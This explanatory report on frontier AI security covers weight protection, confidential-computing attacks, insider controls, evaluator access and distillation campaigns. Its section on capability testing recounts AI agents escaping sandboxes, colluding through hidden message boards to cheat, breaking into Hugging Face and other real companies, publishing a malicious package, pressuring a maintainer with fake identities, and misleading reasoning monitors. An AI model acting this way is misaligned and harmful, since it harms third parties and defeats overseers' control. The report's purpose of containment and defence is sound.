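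Before a developer sends the key to the weights, it needs proof that the machine at the other end really has such a sealed area and is running the right software. Attestation provides this proof. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how it works in a standard from the company OPAQUE:

1. The hardware takes a measurement of the software as it loads, in effect a fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the software.
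2. The developer's key server sends the machine a challenge that it will accept only once, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the challenge with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The key server checks that the signature is genuine and recent, that the manufacturer hasn't withdrawn its backing, and that the measurement matches the approved software.
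5. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only this sealed area can open. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The software inside the sealed area then decrypts the weights, runs the model and returns the answers. An administrator who controls everything else on the machine still can't read the weights. But the method does not show that the approved software is safe. If the software contains a function that returns weights one at a time, the sealed area will run it. RAND therefore wants the sealed area to run only audited code that has no way to output the weights or their key.

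### Attacks on confidential computing

In 2025, researchers published two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that require physical access to the machine. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, both use an interposer, a small device that the attacker fits between a memory module and its slot. Both exploit how these processors encrypt memory: the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted output until the key changes. In TEE.fail, the attacker looks for repeated patterns in the encrypted data and works out secrets from them. In Battering RAM, the attacker makes several addresses point to the same physical location in memory. A lasting fix requires changes to the processor. A third attack from that year, WireTap, also used the connection to the memory, and targeted Intel's SGX protection.

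Guards and locked doors make it much harder to fit an interposer in the developer's own data centre, but they don't help if the attacker buys a similar machine and extracts the key that proves it is genuine. TEE.fail extracted such a key from an Intel system. With it, an attacker could make an ordinary computer look like a sealed one and request the weights. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature looks the same whether or not someone has stolen the key behind it. Hollin's key server should therefore accept only machines on its own list, in known locations. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) adds assurance about which data centre a confidential machine is in.

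*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack from May 2026 that doesn't need physical access. The researchers used a flaw in the firmware of AMD's EPYC Milan processors to run their own code on the part of the chip that handles security. A second flaw then let them read the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key. Developers that use this generation of chips can therefore no longer rely on physical security alone to prevent such attacks.

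RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, and it does protect against a dishonest administrator or an intruder in the operating system. But RAND counts it towards SL4 only if it withstands physical attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that commercial suppliers still left physical attacks out of their threat models. They added that some of the protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the processor beside them, so a compromised processor can expose the AI chips too. A developer that uses confidential computing is therefore still some way from SL4.

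### What SL4 and SL5 add

The higher levels include all the SL3 controls but require the important ones to be implemented in hardware and buildings instead of software. The table lists some of RAND's measures.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few central stores on dedicated machines | Physically separate setups with a few defined connections | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that can't output the weights |
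| What can leave | Limits on some interfaces | A hardware limit on every connection | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, after review by several people |
| How software reaches them | Reviewed functions, limited output or an isolated room | Simple hardware that can't run arbitrary code | Outside connections only where the public service depends on them |
| Physical access | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints | No two people can get in without further approval | Armed guards; nobody works alone |
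| Security staff | Two dozen or 5% of all staff, whichever is more | About 100 | The same, plus a team that hunts for unknown flaws |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

RAND calls a layer independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. If testers get through one layer, RAND counts that as a failure of the whole system, even if the other layers stop them. More layers are required against more capable attackers because the most capable states can be expected to already know of several flaws that the defenders don't.

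Some of RAND's figures may need revising. Under a limit of 50 gigabytes a month, a two-terabyte model would take 40 months to copy out, but a version compressed to a sixteenth of that size would take about eleven weeks. Having several people review each transfer would then protect the weights more than the limit would.

Developers can't reach SL4 or SL5 quickly just by spending more, partly because some of the hardware, such as the sealed devices in the table, doesn't exist yet. Banks and other organisations keep encryption keys in tamperproof boxes called hardware security modules, and RAND would like a version that could hold and run a whole model. Thiergart and colleagues point out that chip makers have to include security features before tapeout, when they send the finished design to be manufactured, so a developer that waits until it orders chips to ask for these features is several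 years too late.

The draft standard would also change how researchers train models. Systems with direct access to the weights would sit in a "weight enclave" inside a single building. They would run only tested and signed code, and nobody could write code interactively there. Staff would have to carry any transfer above the outbound limit on encrypted drives. Developers might no longer be able to train one model across several sites, as some do now. The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. That date assumes that they start work on buildings and chips now.

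All this effort may be unnecessary, or it may not be enough. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the top operations of the most capable states. Nobody has built an SL5 system, so there is no experience to settle the disagreement. Hollin can still take the cheap early steps, such as leaving room for a shielded area in its next building and writing security features into its next chip contract.

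### Vetting, training and testing staff

Technical limits hinder insiders, but some people must always have access. Appendix 4.4 of the Code requires background checks on employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights or might reasonably get it, and training in how to recognise and report an insider threat. It also prescribes isolated environments and checks on training data to guard against models copying themselves out or sabotaging work. Hollin should also give each coding agent its own account, with only the access its task requires, rather than let it use an engineer's permissions.

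RAND recommends background checks for every employee and an extensive screening, repeated every six months, for those with access to the weights. The SL5 draft sets out five tiers of vetting, and the top two include interviews with the employee and their referees. It acknowledges that a private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government, and leaves open whether private vetting could be enough for SL5. Requiring a second person's approval partly makes up for this limitation, because it protects the weights from a single dishonest employee whom the background check missed.

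Training has to explain how spies recruit. RAND describes how a foreign agent can hide who they work for and adopt whatever identity suits the target. The agent might pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who thinks that AI companies are too secretive, or offer a plan to slow AI down to one who thinks that it is moving too fast. Loyalty to the country or the company offers little protection if the employee doesn't know that either is under attack. Colleagues can help, because in almost 40% of the American defence cases that RAND cites, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. But this only helps a company if staff can report a concern without feeling that they are accusing a friend of a crime.

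The value of integrity tests is less certain. The Code calls for periodic tests, in which a company might, for example, have someone pose as a recruiter and offer staff money for a file. RAND says nobody knows how well such tests predict real behaviour, although some kinds seem to deter misconduct. The tests can also damage trust between the security team and the researchers whose reports it depends on. It would be sensible to tell staff that tests happen, and to use the results to improve training before using them to punish anyone.

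A company's security goal determines which insiders it tries to stop. Under the ASL-3 standard it described in May 2025, Anthropic aimed to stop "basic" insiders, meaning people without access to the systems that process weights. The standard excluded insiders who had such access or could request it, though Anthropic's two-person approval still applied to them. These employees could copy the weights most easily, so it matters which insiders a company means when it says its standard "covers insiders".

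### Hiring from intelligence agencies

Frontier developers have begun to recruit people who have worked in intelligence. In November 2026, *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a *Financial Times* investigation, which reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles. Anthropic had recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents needed permission to enter the Superintelligence Lab's building.

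Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure its employees. Constantin lists a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room among the cases that have drawn Silicon Valley's attention to spying.

At SL4, RAND expects a security team to include at least ten people with practical experience of state-level attackers, and few people gain that experience outside government. Hiring former intelligence officers therefore meets a real need, but it is weak evidence that the weights are well protected. A former officer can design a good insider-threat programme and still lack the authority to revoke a star researcher's access.

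### Reducing Hollin's 200 people

Of the 200 people on Hollin's list, 100 could steal a readable copy of the weights. They are the 15 who can copy the weights and the 85 who run experiments.

The team asks each person what they did with the weights in the past three months. Only six of the 15 have made a copy for a good reason. The other nine got permission to copy the weights while setting up a data centre and never gave it up. Together with the 85 experimenters, these nine make 94 people who need another way to work. Sixty of them only fine-tune or test the model and can use reviewed functions. Another 24 need to run unusual code and move to the environment with limited output. The last ten study the model's inner workings and will have to use an isolated room, because they need to read the weights directly.

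At Hollin, 16 people can still read or copy the full weights, and a second person has to approve every copy. The 24 people in the limited environment each get one gigabyte of output a month, the quota RAND suggests. One of them acting alone would need more than ten years to take out a 125-gigabyte copy, but an intruder who controlled all 24 accounts could do it in just over five months. The security team therefore monitors the group's total output as well as each person's.

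The 100 who query the model keep their access through a text-only interface, and Hollin continues to log what they do. The model they use may have few restrictions, and although they can't copy it, they can still do harm by letting others use it. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given to a contractor.

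Until Hollin builds its isolated room, the ten researchers must choose between slower work in the limited environment and an exception to the rules.

### Exceptions that outlive their reasons

Many good access systems fail when exceptions are made. Suppose Hollin's public service goes down when only one engineer is awake. She uses an emergency account that skips the second approval, copies the weights to a spare server and restores the service in forty minutes. Afterwards, nobody closes the account or deletes the copy, and the spare server is on a part of the network with no outbound limit. Each decision that night was reasonable, but Hollin now has an unregistered copy of the weights that an attacker could reach with one stolen password.

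The company can prevent most of this. It can keep two approvers on call, make emergency access expire after two hours, and alert the whole security team whenever someone uses it. The next morning, someone who wasn't involved in the repair should account for every file that moved. RAND goes further at SL5 and forbids staff from ever breaking a security rule to restore a service. A developer with millions of customers will find that hard to accept, which is a good reason to rehearse the emergency procedure.

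Exceptions made for research develop more slowly. RAND notes that much popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights, so using it breaks the SL3 rules on interfaces. A researcher with a deadline will ask for a two-week exemption, and a manager who wants the results will renew it. After a year, the team will treat the exemption as normal practice. Hollin could pay an engineer to adapt the tool for the limited environment, which would cost less than permanently weakening its security.

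Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work remaining after it introduced ASL-3. Other developers very likely have similar lists. Anyone judging a company's access controls will learn more from the number of open exceptions, the age of the oldest and the name of the person who last renewed it than from the written policy.

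## Running dangerous-capability tests securely

To learn how dangerous a model is, testers have to suspend some of its safety controls. They switch off its filters, give it tools and tell it to attack a practice target. The results show whether the model has reached a capability threshold, which determines how much protection it needs. But the test can itself cause harm, and in the summer of 2026 several organisations disclosed that models under test had acted against real companies and people.

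### Why testers reduce the safeguards

A model that refuses to write malicious code will do badly on a hacking test, but that score doesn't show what the model could do for someone who stole it and trained the refusals away. Testers therefore turn off the classifiers, which are programs that screen a released model's inputs and outputs for prohibited activity, and sometimes use a version of the model without its usual safety training.

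In a capture-the-flag test, a common kind of hacking test, the tester hides a piece of secret information (the flag) on a practice machine and tells the model to break in and find it. The model works as an agent, running commands for hours inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep its actions from affecting anything outside it.

Testers also have to let the model work for a long time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears, so a test that stops early can lead a developer to protect the model too weakly. But letting the model do more work also makes the test more dangerous. In OpenAI's incident, the agents using very large amounts of reasoning did most of the damage.

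### OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the sandboxes had no direct internet access but shared an internal service for installing software, which could reach the internet. From 8 July, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to get online. They also used the service to leave each other messages, although each was meant to work alone.

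The agents were looking for answers to their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. An internal research model did most of the work behind the intrusion, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

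None of this improved the agents' scores. Most already had the flag but kept going because they wrongly expected the grading program to check how they had found it. The test's design added to the problem. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, it went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, when agents were breaking into its research systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found that Hugging Face had already replaced some of the credentials the agents had collected.

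OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs. In late May an internal team observed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to an ExploitGym test and the message board, but they advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity took down the shared service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, one day before the agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The June alert is the most instructive of these warnings because the test continued even though the tool worked and the staff understood much of what they saw.

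OpenAI already had a better tool in monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It later found that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The monitoring and isolation rules that OpenAI introduced in August now cover such tests, and it is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

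### A connection left open at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

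All four cases arose in capture-the-flag exercises that an outside evaluation company, Irregular, had built. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was open. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The results differed by model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four runs the model attacked the real one, and it downloaded user data and deleted records.
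- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.
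- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected anything. The January case went unnoticed for about seven months, which suggests that other developers can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that their tests stayed contained.

Anthropic at first judged the cases to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), and now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they pursued the task recklessly. The research model's decision to stop also now looks less reassuring, because the model carried on attacking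 in most of the repeats when researchers restarted that run from different points.

In response, Anthropic paused its cyber tests and built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It also wrote rules for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. In October, after reporting further unintended actions on real websites, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

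### Internet access by design at AISI

AISI had left the internet connection open on purpose, its *Incident Report* explains, to give the agents the tools a human attacker would have. It was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks, by running seven models on them 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

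In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on someone's vigilance.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The team stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general network monitoring because nobody had set up live monitoring for this test. Some prompts contained an error that led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. The error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents in other runs had the information they needed and still acted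 this way.

None of AISI's agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's internal systems. The sandbox protected AISI but not anyone the agents could reach over the internet.

### What the cases have in common

Meta and Google have confirmed similar events, covered in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Because five leading organisations were affected, the fault probably lies more in how the field ran its tests than in any one organisation's carelessness. The table compares the causes at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI.

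| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Closed, apart from a shared service that agents exploited | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Task | 198 of 898 tasks never solved by its models | Some intended targets out of reach | Some prompts made the task seem impossible |
| Safeguards | Production safeguards off | Cyber classifiers off | Cyber classifiers off |
| Monitoring | Reasoning monitors not applied to these tests | Mostly samples of transcripts, after the run | General network monitoring only |
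| How the tester found out | Security alert, after the victim had announced the breach | Search of old transcripts | Security alert |
| Delay in finding out | 11 days from the July escape | Up to seven months | Three days |

The internet connection was different in each case, so it can't be the only cause. All three organisations gave a persistent agent some tasks that it couldn't complete, or seemed unable to complete, as intended. None had a monitor on the test that could stop the agent when it went elsewhere for a solution.

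On 21 July, a week before it discovered its own incident, AISI had published a relevant warning that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Looking up an answer on a website and breaking into a company to find it are both shortcuts, and which one an agent can take depends on its capabilities and which systems it can reach.

### A procedure for running a test

The three organisations' fixes are similar enough to combine into one procedure. Most of the details come from the rules for outside testers in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic also applies these rules to its own tests.

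1. Confirm the isolation before every evaluation. Staff check the sandbox's configuration and connections, then tell the model to look for a way out and to stop and report if it finds one. They do this under close supervision, without internet access and preferably inside a second sandbox.
2. Keep the internet closed unless someone can justify opening it for this particular test. The only outside connection should be to the model itself.
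3. Check that the task has a solution within the permitted scope, and state the scope in the prompt as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" remains a valid instruction if someone has misconfigured the network, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
4. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run. If the model leaves the permitted scope, the monitor ends the exercise and alerts a person.
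5. Name the person who can stop the run, and the person who must approve restarting it.
6. Reassess the design whenever a more capable model takes the test. AISI acknowledges that open internet access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models and that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it made similar changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI had tightened its internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. AISI could then resume most of its evaluations. The first phase had taken about two months, during which the government had less information about the most dangerous abilities of new models. AISI would have avoided that gap by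 building the controls beforehand.

The rule on internet access makes the tests somewhat less realistic, because a human attacker would go online. Testers can partly make up for this by loading the necessary tools into the sandbox beforehand. AISI had opened the connection mainly so that agents could download such tools.

Live monitoring is worthwhile because the behaviour is rare. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006. A reviewer who read a random tenth of those transcripts would have had a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance of missing all six. Even a reviewer who found one would have found it only after the damage was done.

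A model's reasoning can mislead monitors that read nothing else, which is a serious weakness. When Anthropic tried its new monitors of this kind on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated statements that its environment was simulated convinced the monitors too. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the same behaviour reliably. A simple rule that ends the run when data goes to an unapproved address would be even harder to defeat this way, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. OpenAI's results with reasoning monitors were much better, which is a good argument for using both reasoning monitors and a rule of this kind.

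Suppose Hollin starts a set of hacking tests at six on a Friday evening. Anthropic's incident runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so Hollin's could continue until four on Sunday morning. Hollin needs someone on call all weekend who can end the tests without first reaching the head of research. That person shouldn't be the researcher who needs the results by Monday. Hollin also writes down beforehand that any unexpected outside connection ends the run, so the person on call doesn't have to judge whether the connection is serious enough to stop for, as OpenAI's staff had to in June.

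Better training could make models less likely to behave this way, but it isn't yet reliable enough to replace containment. In a simulation of one of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. AISI (2026) concluded in October that environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

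*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Developers sometimes discount such behaviour because the model said it thought nothing was real. In the paper's replications of AISI's test, the model often justified its attacks by calling the people involved simulated, but it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people.

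### Why outside evaluators need deep access

Developers also ask outside evaluators to test their models, because staff under commercial pressure can overlook problems in their own work. An evaluator who can only send questions to the finished product will mostly learn how well its safeguards work. The evaluator needs a version with fewer safeguards to measure the model's underlying ability, and may need to see the model's internal calculations to investigate whether it is hiding an ability. Each further kind of access gives an attacker more to gain from breaking into the evaluator's systems.

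Evaluators also need enough time. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, studied how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of that investigation more alarming than the incident. METR's agreement with Anthropic on Anthropic's own incidents runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of those incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Those terms allow a much deeper investigation but give METR more sensitive material to protect.

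### Matching access to risk

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, proposed a method for deciding how much access to give. RUSI developed it through three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in total, including staff from frontier developers. Google, a developer that stands to benefit from limits on access, supported the project financially or otherwise, although evaluators also took part.

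Their access-risk matrix gives indicative severity ratings for seven risks under each of six types of access. The types range from querying the model to examining its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. The risks are theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended.

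At the low end, suppose Hollin gives an evaluator an account for sending text to an unreleased model and reading the answers. The evaluator can't copy the weights through it. But a rival could use large numbers of answers to train an imitation, and anyone who stole the password could use a model with few restrictions. The account might also stay open after the contract ends. Hollin can reduce these risks with an expiry date, a limit on queries, strong authentication and a log.

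Another evaluator needs the most access, because it has to examine the model's internal calculations and adjust its weights. This access makes theft and manipulation real possibilities, so a password with an expiry date isn't enough. Hollin should bring this evaluator into the isolated room it is building for its own researchers, provide a separate copy of the model, and check everything that leaves the room. It should delete the copy afterwards so that nobody mistakes the altered version for the original.

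Hurel and colleagues sort the controls into technical, procedural and contractual measures and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. Assigning responsibility is useful because Anthropic's incidents began with a misunderstanding between a developer and an evaluator. A contract naming who had to check the network connection would have made the mistake less likely.

The seven risks in the matrix, published in May 2026, concern what people might take from a model or do to it. None is specifically about a model under test attacking someone else, a gap that became obvious within two months. The danger in the summer's incidents came from models whose safeguards had been reduced and whose tools could reach the outside world, and it didn't require the testers to have access to weights or internals. A developer using the matrix should therefore add an eighth risk, harm to third parties,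 and rate it by what the agent can reach as well as what the evaluator can see.

### The Code's rules on evaluators

Appendix 3 of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access to a model, including, where appropriate, its internals and versions with few safeguards. Teams must also receive relevant information, enough computing power and enough time (for example, at least 20 business days). Signatories must consider the security risks this access creates and take appropriate measures against them.

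The Code also requires independent outside evaluations, with two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need one if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable model that has already gone through the Code's process. It also doesn't need one if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluators, but it must then account for the added uncertainty. To qualify, evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in testing models, have appropriate information security, and agree to protect any confidential information they receive.

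These rules require a developer to provide access and secure it, so the developer cannot cite security as a blanket reason to refuse. But an evaluator could meet a requirement for "appropriate" information security by protecting its documents and passwords, and still run the model in a sandbox with an open connection. Hollin should therefore write the testing procedure into its contracts, ask the evaluator to prove before each evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and keep the ability to cut off the model.

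## Security at release, in use and at retirement

After testing a model, a developer has to decide who may use it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) included in this decision whether to offer the model through an API, which lets other programs send it requests, or to publish the weights. The developer can also keep the model to itself or give it only to vetted users.

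| Release | Who can use the model | What changes in the threat model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Staff and the company's own agents | Insiders and intruders remain the main attackers | All access |
| Vetted users | Chosen customers, researchers or agencies | Attackers can steal or borrow a customer's login | Any account |
| Public service | Anyone who can open an account | Attackers can send millions of queries, and more servers hold the weights | Any account or the whole service, but not past answers |
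| Public weights | Anyone who can download the files | Nobody needs to steal the model, and anyone can retrain it | Nothing |

The first three options add new attackers to the existing ones, such as spies who wanted the weights before release and still want them afterwards. Vetting keeps the number of accounts small, but vetted users often get a model with fewer restrictions. The developer has also usually checked only the customer, not everyone the customer lets in. The group that reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so through a contractor's access.

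### A release checklist

A developer can use the following list for any release, with the last row only for public weights.

| Before release, confirm that | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The threat model covers this kind of release | A dated revision, with the name of the person who approved it |
| The released model is the one the testers evaluated | Matching signatures on the two files |
| The register lists every copy of the weights | A network search from the past week that found no others |
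| The public interface can't return weights | A review of every function and a red team's report |
| The company can detect coordinated accounts | Results of an exercise in which staff ran a fake campaign |
| Partners protect their copies | Contracts, and an audit or technical proof |
| Someone can cut off access at any hour | A timed drill |
| The risk is acceptable without any safeguards | Tests of a version with its refusals trained away |

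The second row is easy to get wrong because developers often keep fine-tuning a model after its main evaluation. If the signatures differ, someone has to explain what changed and which tests to repeat.

### Copying a model through its answers

A public service exposes the model to distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A rival writes prompts about the ability it wants, collects the teacher's answers, and fine-tunes the student on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects when competitors distil its models through fraudulent accounts and against its terms of use.

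The rival can train its own model on the answers instead of stealing the weights. Suppose Hollin, the fictional developer, has spent months training a model to find faults in long programs. Thousands of worked solutions would give a rival's model examples to imitate and spare the rival much of Hollin's trial and error. Written reasoning is especially useful because it includes the steps as well as the result. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and also had Claude grade answers so that it served as a reward model for DeepSeek's own training.

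A student model is only a partial copy of its teacher. The rival still needs a capable model to start from, chips to train it, and prompts that cover the abilities the rival wants to copy. The student is also unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, so a dangerous ability may transfer without the refusals that went with it.

### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running distillation campaigns against Claude. In June, it told US senators about a campaign by Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By September, it had identified seven Chinese companies running such campaigns, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

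| Disclosed | Company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | About 24,000 across all three companies | Over 150,000 |
| | Moonshot | | Over 3.4 million |
| | MiniMax | | Over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | 25,000 | Nearly 29 million |
| September | Alibaba (one campaign) | No figure | 151 million |

The September figure for Alibaba may include the exchanges that Anthropic reported in June.

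On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) jointly warned about distillation by Chinese companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work on models and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction.

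The evidence that the campaigns took place is stronger than the evidence of what they achieved. Anthropic traced accounts through network addresses and request data, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the student models improved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the collected answers.

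Anthropic also has an interest in the matter. It competes with these companies and supports restricting chip sales to them, and it argues that the campaigns justify those restrictions. The Brookings Institution, which Just Security cites, more cautiously says that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come close to American performance with far less computing power. Some details in the agencies' warning also look wrong. The agencies date DeepSeek's use of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025.

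Most of the campaigns relied on resellers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so companies there bought access through proxy services that run large networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some companies also sent their own customers' prompts to Claude and passed off the answers as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). Others bought transcripts from resellers, which a developer would struggle to detect because the buyer never contacts its service.

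### Defences and their cost to users

Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of weights but don't help much against distillation, because the attacker wants the model's ordinary answers. If each answer in Alibaba's 29 million exchanges had filled a 3-kilobyte page, the total would have been about 87 gigabytes, which is less than Hollin's five million users receive in a day.

Per-account rate limits are also weak. In that campaign the average account made about 1,160 exchanges, or fewer than 20 a day if the campaign lasted two months. A limit low enough to stop those accounts would stop many ordinary customers too. Rate limits are still useful because they force an attacker to open many accounts, which gives the developer a pattern to look for.

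Identity checks make each false account more expensive. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because attackers exploited those routes most often. The extra work falls on students, independent researchers and new firms, who may have little paperwork to prove who they are. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described this as a trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use. A check at sign-up also can't stop a verified customer from reselling access later.

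Developers can detect more misuse by comparing accounts. A single request to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts are suspicious. Other signs of coordinated misuse include shared payment details, synchronised timing, and new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

This kind of detection can also flag genuine users. Suppose Hollin has five million genuine users and a detector that catches 90% of false accounts but wrongly flags one genuine user in a thousand. Against a campaign with 25,000 false accounts, it would flag 22,500 of them and 5,000 genuine users. If the attacker had only 500 accounts, it would flag 450 of them and the same 5,000 genuine users, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would belong to genuine users. Hollin would need further evidence before closing any flagged account.

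The agencies recommend that the developer subtly change the model's answers to suspected attackers, for example by giving less detailed reasoning or varying the style. The developer wouldn't tell the account holder, because an attacker who knew could switch to another account. However, a customer flagged by mistake would pay for a worse product without knowing there was anything to appeal.

The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. That works for researchers the developer knows, but someone testing the model independently through an ordinary account could look much like a distiller, receive weaker answers, and report that the model is less capable than it is. Hollin would do better to first ask a suspicious account for more proof of identity, and to alter answers only after a person has reviewed the evidence.

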